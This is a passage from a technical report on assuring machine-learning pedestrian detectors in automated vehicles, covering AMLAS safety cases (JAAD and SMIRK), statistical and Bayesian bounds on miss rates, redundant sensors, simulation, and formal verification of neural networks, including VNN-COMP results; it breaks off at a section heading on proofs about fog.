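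Balanced data contain enough examples of every class and every important feature. A set with equal numbers of pedestrians and cyclists may still contain few children, so the developer has to count examples by feature as well as by class. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 93.6% of the training data for a model that detects kidney failure came from men.

Even data with all four properties give misleading test results if the test set contains near-copies of training images. Successive video frames are almost identical, and a classifier can also learn the background of a familiar street. AMLAS requires verification data that the developers never see, in addition to the development data and the developers' own test data, because developers who know the verification images tend to fix the errors on those images without fixing the general weakness. For pedestrian images, a strong way to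 separate the sets is to put all images from one street or city into the same set. Hawkins and colleagues similarly mention separating medical data by hospital.

### Why results for each group matter

Testers should report results for each group of pedestrians as well as the overall result. The following figures are invented, with error rates far above a realistic safety budget to make the pattern easy to see:

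| Pedestrians | Encounters | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, fully visible | 7,000 | 35 | 99.5% |
| Day, partly hidden | 1,500 | 45 | 97.0% |
| Night, fully visible | 1,300 | 40 | 96.9% |
| Night, partly hidden | 200 | 80 | 60.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 98.0% |

Partly hidden pedestrians at night account for 2% of encounters but 40% of misses. The overall figure hides this problem, and so does splitting the results by one condition at a time, because recall is 92.0% for all pedestrians at night and 92.6% for all partly hidden ones. Testers have to combine conditions to find it, as in the coverage table. A developer who sees the result for this group can restrict the vehicle to daylight or collect more images of partly hidden pedestrians at night.

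Paterson and colleagues advise testers to include a higher proportion of difficult cases in the verification data than the vehicle would normally meet. This helps testers find weaknesses, but it also means that the overall miss rate on the data is not the miss rate on the road. To estimate the miss rate on the road, the developer has to weight the miss rate for each group of cases by how often the vehicle will meet that group.

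### Pedestrian crossings and the JAAD videos

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), by researchers from York and the car-parts supplier Bosch, was an early application of the York approach. The researchers imagined a self-driving car approaching a crossing. The ODD was British roads in daylight and variable weather, and they assumed that people crossed only at crossings.

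They wrote 17 requirements. From 50 metres away, the detector had to recognise everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It could miss an object in at most one frame in five, and had to place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. It also had to work throughout the ODD and cope with defined component failures. The other 14 requirements concerned the data. For example, each labelled box had to contain the whole pedestrian but be no more than 10% larger than necessary.

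The 50-metre figure came from the stopping distance at 60 km/h, assuming the car loses 20 km/h per second. Braking at that rate takes only about 25 metres, so the requirement was stricter than the calculation justified.

The team trained a neural network on JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and checked the data against the requirements:

| Property | What the check found |
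|---|---|
| Relevant | No British locations or pelican crossings (a British type with signals); no people with disabilities, too little ethnic variety, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
| Complete | Some rain and snow, but no fog, sunsets or running pedestrians; most people much closer than 50 metres; no images showing the effects of system failures |
| Accurate | Little information on how anyone had checked the labels |
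| Balanced | No control over how many examples each feature had |

Gauerhof and colleagues accepted the cameras as relevant because their resolution was compatible with that of the car's camera. This was generous, because they had justified the requirement by pointing out that lenses distort images differently, and they noted elsewhere that the videos came from consumer cameras.

The detector's log-average miss rate, an average over settings that allow different numbers of false detections, was 29.0% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. For fully visible people it was 8.0% at heights of 100 to 200 pixels but 46.8% at 50 to 75 pixels. It reached 62.2% for small figures more than three-quarters hidden. Small figures are usually far away, so the detector was probably weakest at the distances where the car needed to detect pedestrians.

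The team could not test misses across successive frames or the effect of a worn lens. They also could not test the detector in unfamiliar places, because the images covered only five locations and most videos came from one of them. The paper does not explain how they separated training images from test images. They concluded that a public data set such as JAAD was not sufficient for their safety requirements. They would not have learned from the miss rate alone that the data contained no people with umbrellas.

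### SMIRK's published safety case

Two years later, Borg and colleagues published the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system. They believe it was the first complete application of AMLAS by a team that did not include its inventors. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, still cites it as an example of combining a safety case with a runtime monitor.

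SMIRK's ODD was a single-lane country road through open fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car drove at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who was always upright. The team adapted many of its requirements from the JAAD study.

The simulator provided eight human figures, each moving through 616 scenarios, and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, to test for false alarms. The team divided the figures among the three data sets so that each test of the recogniser used new figures. Engineers from a different company carried out the verification, using 208,884 images. These images are weak evidence about pedestrians in general because they contained only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

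Borg and colleagues chose proportions of men, women and children close to those in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with extra women to reduce possible bias. But this balance applied only to the whole data set, and the development data contained two men, one woman and no children. The system still recognised the child in 99.4% of images within 80 metres, although plain green fields make this an easy test.

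The verification results were:

| Measure | Limit | Recogniser alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The recogniser met the limit on false detections only with the monitor. The last row has two limits because the paper's written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of runs, but its results table allows 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% meets only the 3% limit. Borg and colleagues report the requirement as satisfied and do not explain why the two limits differ.

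The subgroup results show another problem, which the paper does not discuss. With the monitor on, SMIRK missed the construction worker in 2,600 images (3.8%) but the woman in only 87 (0.13%). With the monitor off, it missed the worker in 54 images and the woman in 74. The monitor was trained on figures in casual and business clothes, so it may have rejected the worker because he looked different from them. SMIRK also missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The team recorded this weakness in its erroneous behaviour log but did not apply the 7% limit to this group separately.

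The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost full speed. In 13 further scenarios with basic shapes, SMIRK never braked unnecessarily. The team chose the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations to cover every pair of conditions, but six types of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all.

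Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle. The simulator contained little besides pedestrians and basic shapes, so the recogniser had few chances to mistake something else for a person. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed details of who had contributed what, which the team accepts weakens the study.

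Both studies are old, so their error rates do not show how well current detectors perform. The problems they found, such as missing groups and inconsistent limits, can occur in newer models too.

### Does following the process make a component safe?

The main objection to AMLAS is that a developer can complete every stage and still have an unsafe component. SMIRK's safety case includes all 34 artefacts that the 2021 guide calls for, yet one of its requirements has two different limits. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case must show why the evidence is sufficient, which a checklist of good practices cannot do. It also notes the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance because they are very difficult to write and review well.

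In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues base the claim that a model meets its safety requirements on the verification results. The documents about data and training only add confidence, so they cannot make up for a failed test. AMLAS states that good data make it possible to develop a model that meets the requirements, but cannot guarantee safety on their own.

This answer is sound only if the requirements are right and the tests are representative. AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's safety analysis has produced the right requirements, so Paterson and colleagues tell developers to combine it with guidance for the whole system, such as ISO 21448. They also describe a team that applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team found that the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during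 design, so the team had to reassess its hazard analysis.

There is little evidence so far that AMLAS makes components safer. Published applications show that teams can follow it and that it helps them find gaps, but Paterson and colleagues cite no comparison with components developed without it. They are still evaluating the method. They list three open questions: how to define precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence remains valid after release.

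## How much testing does a claim about failure rates need?

Under the illustrative pedestrian budget, the vehicle may miss one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. If a developer tests the classifier in 10,000 encounters and sees no misses, that is weak evidence that the classifier meets the budget, because one that misses one pedestrian in 20,000, five times the budget, would pass the same test 61% of the time.

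### The zero-failure bound

If the true miss rate is p and encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n encounters without a miss, the upper limit is therefore about 3/n. To bring that limit down to one miss in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 1,000 km, that means 300 million km, or almost seven years for 100 cars driving day and night at 50 km/h.

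The 95% means that a classifier with a miss rate exactly at the limit would pass only one test in 20. It is not the probability that this particular classifier meets the limit.

If one miss occurs, the tester needs enough encounters for "at most one miss" to have a 5% chance, which is about 474,000. A good classifier can also fail through bad luck:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the budget | Chance of passing if it is a tenth |
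|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |

A developer whose classifier is only twice as good as required will probably fail whichever of the three tests they choose. They need either a much better classifier or a much longer test. They must also fix the number of allowed misses in advance. If they plan for 300,000 encounters and extend the test to 474,000 after a miss, a classifier exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A regulator should therefore ask for the test plan as well as the result.

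The budget assumes that every miss causes a collision, so counting encounters instead of collisions shortens the drive only if the developer can collect encounters without driving the distance between them. Staging 300,000 encounters on a test track would take 5,000 hours at one a minute, but the developer would have to show that they resemble encounters on the road.

### What can invalidate the result

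Encounters are not independent if a test fleet keeps meeting the same people in the same places. Suppose each combination of person, clothing and background appears 100 times, and the classifier responds the same way each time. The 300,000 encounters then include only 3,000 different ones, so the upper limit on the miss rate is one in 1,000, a hundred times the budget.

The test must also match the operational profile. Suppose a classifier misses one pedestrian in a million by day and one in 10,000 at night. If 1% of the test encounters happen at night, its average miss rate in the test is about one in 500,000, and it has a 55% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a miss. If 20% of encounters in service happen at night, it misses one pedestrian in 48,000, twice the budget.

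The bound applies only to the model the developer tested, not to a retrained version. Developers may want to argue from a trend instead, such as a fall in disengagements (when a human driver takes over). Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reject this as evidence of safety. A trend can improve even though the latest update made the vehicle worse, and nobody would notice until the next failure. Disengagements may also fall because drivers come to trust the system and intervene less.

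Finally, the tester has to know about every miss, and wrong labels can hide some. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include label errors in the calculation. In their example, a classifier may miss at most two stop signs in 1,000, and the developer must show this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 images. With perfect labels, the classifier passes if the test finds fewer than 149 misses. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label hides a miss, the test must find fewer than 64.

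Kläs and colleagues treat use outside the ODD in the same way. They assume that the classifier fails on every image from outside it, for instance after the car has crossed a border. If one image in 2,000 is of this kind, the tolerated miss rate in the test falls from 0.2% to 0.15%. A runtime monitor can offset this. In the example, it catches 85 of 200 failures, which supports a claim that it catches at least 30% of them. With that claim, the tolerated miss rate rises to 0.21%.

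The same calculation gives a much worse result for the pedestrian budget. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, hidden misses could use up the whole budget, and even a test that found no misses would not be enough.

### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show how safe they are. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The engineering news article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. According to Zhao and colleagues, RAND calculated that showing a rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles if some deaths occurred during the test.

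In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated the cost of labelling the images for such a test in Germany. They required automated driving to be at least ten times safer than human driving and allowed perception errors to cause at most half of the remaining deaths. In the best case, people would have to label 1.5 trillion images by hand for about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of their inputs are rough guesses, but even if the estimate is 100 times too high, the labelling would cost €12 billion.

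These calculations show that a developer cannot prove a low death rate by test driving before release. Ten million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 27 times the human rate. Fleets in service drive much farther, and the robotaxi company Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, but such data are not available when a developer first decides whether to release a system.

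### Testing two sensors separately

A developer can reduce testing by giving the vehicle two channels, for instance a camera and a lidar, each with its own classifier. If the vehicle brakes when either channel detects a pedestrian, it misses only the pedestrians that both channels miss. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of the two channels' rates, so a joint rate of one in 100,000 allows each channel to miss one pedestrian in 316. By the 3/n rule, testing each channel then takes only about 950 encounters without a miss.

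To correct for the chance that either channel passes by luck, Gottschalk and colleagues require each to pass at 97.5% confidence, which raises the number needed to about 1,170. Even with separate test data for each channel, the total is less than a hundredth of 300,000. However, using two channels causes more unnecessary braking, since a false detection by either is enough to stop the car.

The saving depends almost entirely on independence. If each channel has miss rate p and the misses have correlation ρ, then:

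P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is one in 316, a correlation of 0.003 doubles the joint miss rate. With a correlation of 0.60, the vehicle misses about one pedestrian in 530, which is 190 times the budgeted rate.

Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations close to 0.60 between neural networks that classified small images, even when the networks had different training data, designs and starting weights. Giving networks different two-dimensional views of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation more, but not enough for the full saving. Special training could bring the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. A real camera and lidar differ more than two views of a digit do, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a vehicle. But the experiments show that separate development does not guarantee independent errors.

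Testers cannot detect a correlation of 0.003 in 950 encounters, and counting joint misses directly would again take about 300,000. The developer therefore has to argue for independence partly from the design. The developer can look for shared causes of failure, such as heavy rain or an error in both sets of labels, and test both channels together under those conditions. Separate tests are still useful for rejecting a weak channel because they need far fewer encounters. A regulator should not accept the product of two miss rates without evidence about joint misses.

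### Weighting failures by the operational profile

Testers can also try to get more information from each labelled image. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a team that includes Zhao, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong, Opᵢ the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The method has four steps:

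1. Choose cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same label. The distance between the closest examples with different labels sets the maximum size.
2. Estimate each Opᵢ by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. Estimate each λᵢ by generating random inputs in the cell and counting the errors.
4. Add up the results, weighted by Opᵢ, and calculate the uncertainty.

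Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated error rate was 0.49% when they weighted each cell by how common its inputs were, and 0.30% when every cell counted equally. The weighted estimate was higher because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier made most of its errors. The error rate on the ordinary test set was 1.8%.

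Images have far too many pixels for a complete division into cells. The team therefore used a second neural network to compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile from these, and checked a sample of small regions around known images. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately altered images that are hard to classify:

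| Data set | Training | Ordinary test error | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For images of everyday objects, the two measures rank the two classifiers differently. The estimate includes performance on known images whose pixels have been randomly changed, and the ordinarily trained classifier performs poorly on these. How much this matters on the road depends on how often a camera produces such changes. The method assumes that every change within a region is equally likely, but rain and low light alter images in particular patterns. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution should ideally reflect such natural variation.

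They also applied the method to object detectors for a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training made the underwater detector more reliable by their estimate, but its mean average precision fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For the robot, precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness. On a medical model with only 11 inputs, the method agreed with a direct estimate from 100,000 random samples, which supports its arithmetic but doesn't show that it is accurate for images.

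Even the lowest estimate in the table, about one error in 5,600, is 18 times the pedestrian budget. The method also relies on seven assumptions, including that the collected data represent the operational profile, and its confidence limits do not account for the possibility that these are wrong. Developers can use the method to compare versions of a classifier and find the regions that contribute most to the risk, but regulators should not treat the result as a measured miss rate.

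### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything the developer knew before the test. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

Choosing the prior is difficult because a test with few or no failures does little to correct a bad choice. Even priors meant to be neutral give different answers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice, gives more weight to rates near zero than a flat prior does. For the pedestrian budget, a flat prior requires about 300,000 encounters without a miss, while Jeffreys' prior requires about 192,000.

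Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues apply to automated vehicles, does not require a full prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If no failures occur, the worst prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence after n failure-free trials is then:

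θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's question, with a goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the vehicles meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

For the pedestrian budget, with a goal of one miss in 10 million, the formula gives:

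| Confidence in the goal before testing | Encounters without a miss needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The argument's main weakness is that it depends on where the prior confidence comes from. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% confident that the classifier is 100 times better than required needs no testing to be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on the record of similar systems and on safety mechanisms that do not use machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such evidence may justify strong confidence in a vehicle with a simple, independent emergency brake, but strong confidence in a pedestrian classifier on its own is much harder to justify. A regulator should examine the evidence for the prior before looking at the mileage.

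A single failure greatly increases the testing needed. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles if one death occurs, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% initial confidence that the vehicle meets the goal. After a death, the worst prior is one under which a good system would almost never fail, so the death is strong evidence against the vehicle.

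The method can also carry evidence over to a new software version or another city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed when testing from scratch, because that calculation assumes 90% confidence in the new version. A developer who wants to count old mileage therefore needs strong evidence that the update did no harm.

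Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that even this method can be too optimistic when records lack detail. In one example, a monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by failing to intervene makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure and then fails once. If the log records the type of failure, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the calculation requires about a thousandth as many. The targets are illustrative and far stricter than the pedestrian budget, but developers can easily record the type of every failure.

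Salako and Muhammad also found that if the assessor is not certain that decisions are independent, worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero as failure-free results accumulate. A long run without failures could then mean that the vehicle has met only easy conditions. More mileage of the same kind cannot remove that doubt, so the developer has to test the vehicle in different conditions.

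### Simulating rare encounters

Developers can test a system on far more encounters in simulation than on roads. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with just over 20 million driven on roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. But if a simulator only copies the operational profile, most of the simulated driving will be easy cases.

Importance sampling addresses this by generating difficult cases more often and then correcting for it. If case x has probability f(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulation, each miss counts as f(x)/q(x) of a miss:

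estimated miss rate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), added up over the missed cases

Suppose partly hidden pedestrians at night make up 2% of encounters on the road and 50% in the simulation. Each miss in this group counts as 0.04 of a miss. The estimated miss rate is correct on average if the simulation includes every kind of case that can lead to a miss and the assumed road frequencies are right. If such pedestrians actually make up 4% of encounters on the road, this group's contribution to the estimate is half what it should be.

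Another technique, multilevel splitting, breaks a very rare failure into a chain of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million failure becomes six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which the computer can estimate separately. Dong and colleagues used the technique to check small regions around images, and for one handwritten digit it gave an error probability of about 6 in 10 billion billion. No physical test could confirm such a number, and it applies only to the random pixel changes that the computer generated.

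Running more simulated encounters reduces statistical error but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If simulated coats reflect more light than real ones, even a billion runs will give a precise but wrong estimate of the miss rate. Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if the developer justifies its fidelity, covers enough scenarios and validates it with some real-world testing. Salako and Muhammad also note that methods such as importance sampling typically need validated models or detailed data.

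Validation is feasible for common failures but difficult for rare ones. Suppose a simulator indicates that nearly all misses occur in a condition that makes up one encounter in 1,000. An overall miss rate of one in 100,000 then allows the classifier to miss about one pedestrian in 100 in that condition, which the developer can check with 300 real encounters there. But only the simulator supports the claim that the classifier misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 elsewhere. A developer can use the simulation to decide where to test, but a regulator asked to accept the overall miss rate needs separate evidence for the conditions that the developer did not test on the road.

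## What can be proved mathematically about a classifier?

A mathematical proof about a classifier can cover every image in a defined region, including images that no camera has recorded, whereas a test shows only how the classifier responds to the images in the test set. Most such proofs so far cover a small region around a single image.

### Local robustness

Suppose a classifier f labels an image x "pedestrian". It is locally robust at x, within distance e, if every image in that distance gets the same label:

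f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ e

Researchers usually measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. On the common brightness scale from 0 to 255, e = 2 lets each pixel become up to two steps lighter or darker, independently of the others. A verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) checks whether the margin, which is the score of the current label minus the highest score of any other label, is above zero everywhere in the region. If it is, the label cannot change.

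An attack program can search the region for a counterexample, an image that the classifier labels differently. Finding one proves that the label is not the same throughout the region, but the search can fail even when a counterexample exists.

A robust classifier can still give wrong labels. For example, one that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's label is correct and a verifier has proved it robust.

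### A network with two neurons

The calculation is easiest to follow in a tiny network. Its inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

margin = h₂ − 2h₁

At the starting point, h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 1.5 and the margin is 0.5. The simplest way to bound the margin is to track the range of each number separately. Since x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h₂ between 1.3 and 1.7. The margin is then at least 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, it does not certify that the margin stays above zero, though the margin may never actually fall that low.

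In fact it cannot. The bound combines h₂ = 1.3, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with h₁ = 0.7, which needs x₁ = 1.1. Both ReLU inputs stay positive throughout the region, so the exact margin is:

(x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁

The margin's minimum is 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1, so the label cannot change. If the inputs could move by 0.15, the label could change, because x₁ = 1.15 and x₂ = 0.35 give a margin of −0.1.

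### Exact solvers, bounds and random noise

Real networks are harder because many ReLU inputs can be either positive or negative within the region. Exact methods consider both cases. A satisfiability solver asks whether any allowed input gives a negative margin. It tries one case for each neuron and backtracks when the choices contradict each other. A mixed-integer solver represents the choice by a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If a neuron's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), its output h must satisfy:

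h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These conditions force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver then looks for the smallest margin. Given enough time, exact methods either prove robustness or return a counterexample. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion.

Bound propagation is faster. It carries linear formulas rather than separate ranges through the network, and encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. For the two-neuron network, this gives the exact answer of 0.1 because neither neuron is undecided. In a large network, the bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

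Verifiers then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller parts and bounds each one. In the example, even the simple ranges are enough if the verifier splits the range of x₁ at 1.0 and 1.05. The lower bounds for the three parts are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, all above zero. Difficult problems may need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has a probability of at least p (above one half), then no change smaller than R can alter the result:

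R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is measured differently from e, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. A single value could change by more than half its range, but if all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image changed equally, each change would have to be less than half a brightness step.

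Smoothing works for networks of any size because it needs only their outputs. But the system may have to classify thousands of copies of each image, which is hard to do in a moving car. Because the system estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is often less accurate on ordinary images.

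A weaker claim is that only a small share of the images in the region get a different label. Dong and colleagues use this kind of evidence in their reliability estimates. They argue that a yes-or-no answer about the worst case is neither necessary nor realistic, since every application tolerates some risk. Their argument is reasonable for random sensor noise but less so for deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare image that causes an error.

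### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers first tested exact methods on very small networks. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, checked properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 experimental networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. Some checks took days, and others never finished.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen neural network verifiers. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on the same problems. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 report lists 13 tools and 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*,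 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second.

The winner's results show that difficulty depends on more than size:

| Networks | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
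| ACAS Xu (13,000 parameters each) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier (138 million) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers (up to 76,000) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers (up to 1.8 million) | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem. For VGG16, the winner proved 15 properties in under 30 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, so proving them does not show that VGG16 is generally robust. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

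The YOLO result is closest to the pedestrian detector, but the competition version has a much smaller network at its core and takes images of only 52 × 52 pixels. The property is weak because it requires only that at least one box keep detecting the same object, and it does not rule out additional false detections.

Most weights in the traffic-sign networks can take only two values, which saves computing power. Two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but these scores did not reveal the networks' lack of robustness. The winning verifier proved none of the 45 robustness properties and found counterexamples to 36, most of them within seconds.

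Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. On the CIFAR-10 images of everyday objects, one such network in the competition report labels 83.5% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of two brightness steps. Another network labels 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5% for changes of eight steps. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier that Dong and colleagues tested labeled 91.5% of test images correctly but had no such guarantee.

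### Can an outsider trust the verifier?

Verifiers are software and have bugs. The competition's organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. This may reflect a better method or faulty proofs. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

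Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while a computer rounds every result. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 properties as proved, while two other tools each reported counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, each of those two tools must disagree with the winner about at least one property. The competition rules allow both answers when a counterexample meets the output limits only within a small rounding tolerance. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, so that researchers can test tools on the code itself rather than on idealised mathematics.

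A better solution for outsiders is a verifier that outputs a proof that a second, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The competition organisers want to require written proofs eventually, but do not yet.

### The specification gap

A proof of local robustness gives little evidence about most of the ways a pedestrian classifier fails. If thin fog replaces a fifth of the light from a dark coat with white, a pixel with brightness 30 rises to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 255 = 75. That is a change of 45 steps, so a proof that covers changes of up to two steps per pixel does not apply.

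Increasing e to 45 would not help. The region would then include images in which the person has disappeared because a coat of brightness 30 and a wall of brightness 110 have both become 70. A classifier should not have to label those images "pedestrian". Fog changes many pixels together in a pattern, whereas the region allows each pixel to change independently.

Costumes and new kinds of vehicle are even harder to describe mathematically. An image of a person in a carnival costume is not a slightly altered version of any image in the test set, and engineers have no formula that covers all such images. That formula would give them much of the complete specification of a pedestrian, which they used machine learning because they lacked. Verifiers have become much faster, but greater speed does not provide the missing formula.

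### Proofs about fog, camera movement and other real changes

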